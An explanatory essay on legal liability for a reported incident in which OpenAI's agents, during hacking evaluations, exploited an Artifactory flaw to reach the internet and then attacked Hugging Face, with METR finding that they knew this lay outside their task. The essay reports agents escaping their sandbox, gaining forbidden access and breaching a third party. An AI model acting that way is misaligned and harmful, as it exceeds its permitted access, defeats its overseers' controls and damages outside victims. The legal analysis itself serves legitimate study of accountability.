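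Several offences under the federal hacking law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity cover reckless or even accidental damage, but the access itself must be intentional. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. A person who reasoned like this would be in serious legal trouble, but a court can't convict a program. If it treats the agents as OpenAI's tools, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as the user's, it has to ask what OpenAI intended. Nothing public suggests that anyone at the company meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The answer could be different for an operator who discovers that an agent has broken in somewhere and lets it continue.

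Negligence requires no such intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm, and that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. This makes the operator's earlier knowledge the most important evidence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage emphasises that the agents' behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and OpenAI's report gives the dates:

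- On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff discovered that somebody had gained an administrator's control over it, and took it offline.
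- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly answers this by saying that, before restarting, it had removed the shared password that agents had exploited and blocked the flaws it knew about, and that the agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. This may show reasonable care. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. That helps OpenAI less, because a company can be negligent in how it passes on what its staff know.

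One way to judge whether a precaution was worth taking is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose that keeping the evaluations closed for another month would have cost $1 million, and that restarting them carried a 5% chance of a $50 million loss to others. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so OpenAI should have waited. With a 1% chance, the expected loss is $500,000 and restarting was reasonable. These numbers are invented, and courts seldom do the sum explicitly, but it shows why the warnings matter. Each one should have raised OpenAI's estimate of P.

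A victim may struggle to win in court even with strong evidence of carelessness. American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is financial, and the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing passwords may count as purely financial. The hacking law lets victims sue, but not for the negligent design of software.

Gaps like these are one reason to consider a simpler rule. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who write on law and AI, propose attributing the conduct of AI agents to their human principals. The law already holds employers responsible in a similar way. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the employer pays, even if it trained the driver well and told him to slow down. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have to show only that the agents were OpenAI's and that their conduct was wrongful. It would not have to show who ordered the attack,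 a question Shambaugh could answer only with odds.

The rule would work best for cases like this one, where the principal is known and the agents were plainly doing its work. It would need an exception for stolen accounts, since otherwise a company would have to pay for an attack by a thief who used its key. Cases of hijacked agents are harder, because the owner is both a victim and the person best placed to have prevented the hijack. The rule would change the law of damages more than criminal law, because attributing an agent's conduct to a person would not establish what that person intended.

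Making companies pay for everything their agents do could also affect how often anyone learns the truth. Companies would have more reason to supervise their agents, but also more reason to keep quiet when someone else's findings start to match their own. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the match on the day it found it, and let outsiders read transcripts that a lawyer might have preferred to keep private. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its report, it was aware of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting such investigations.
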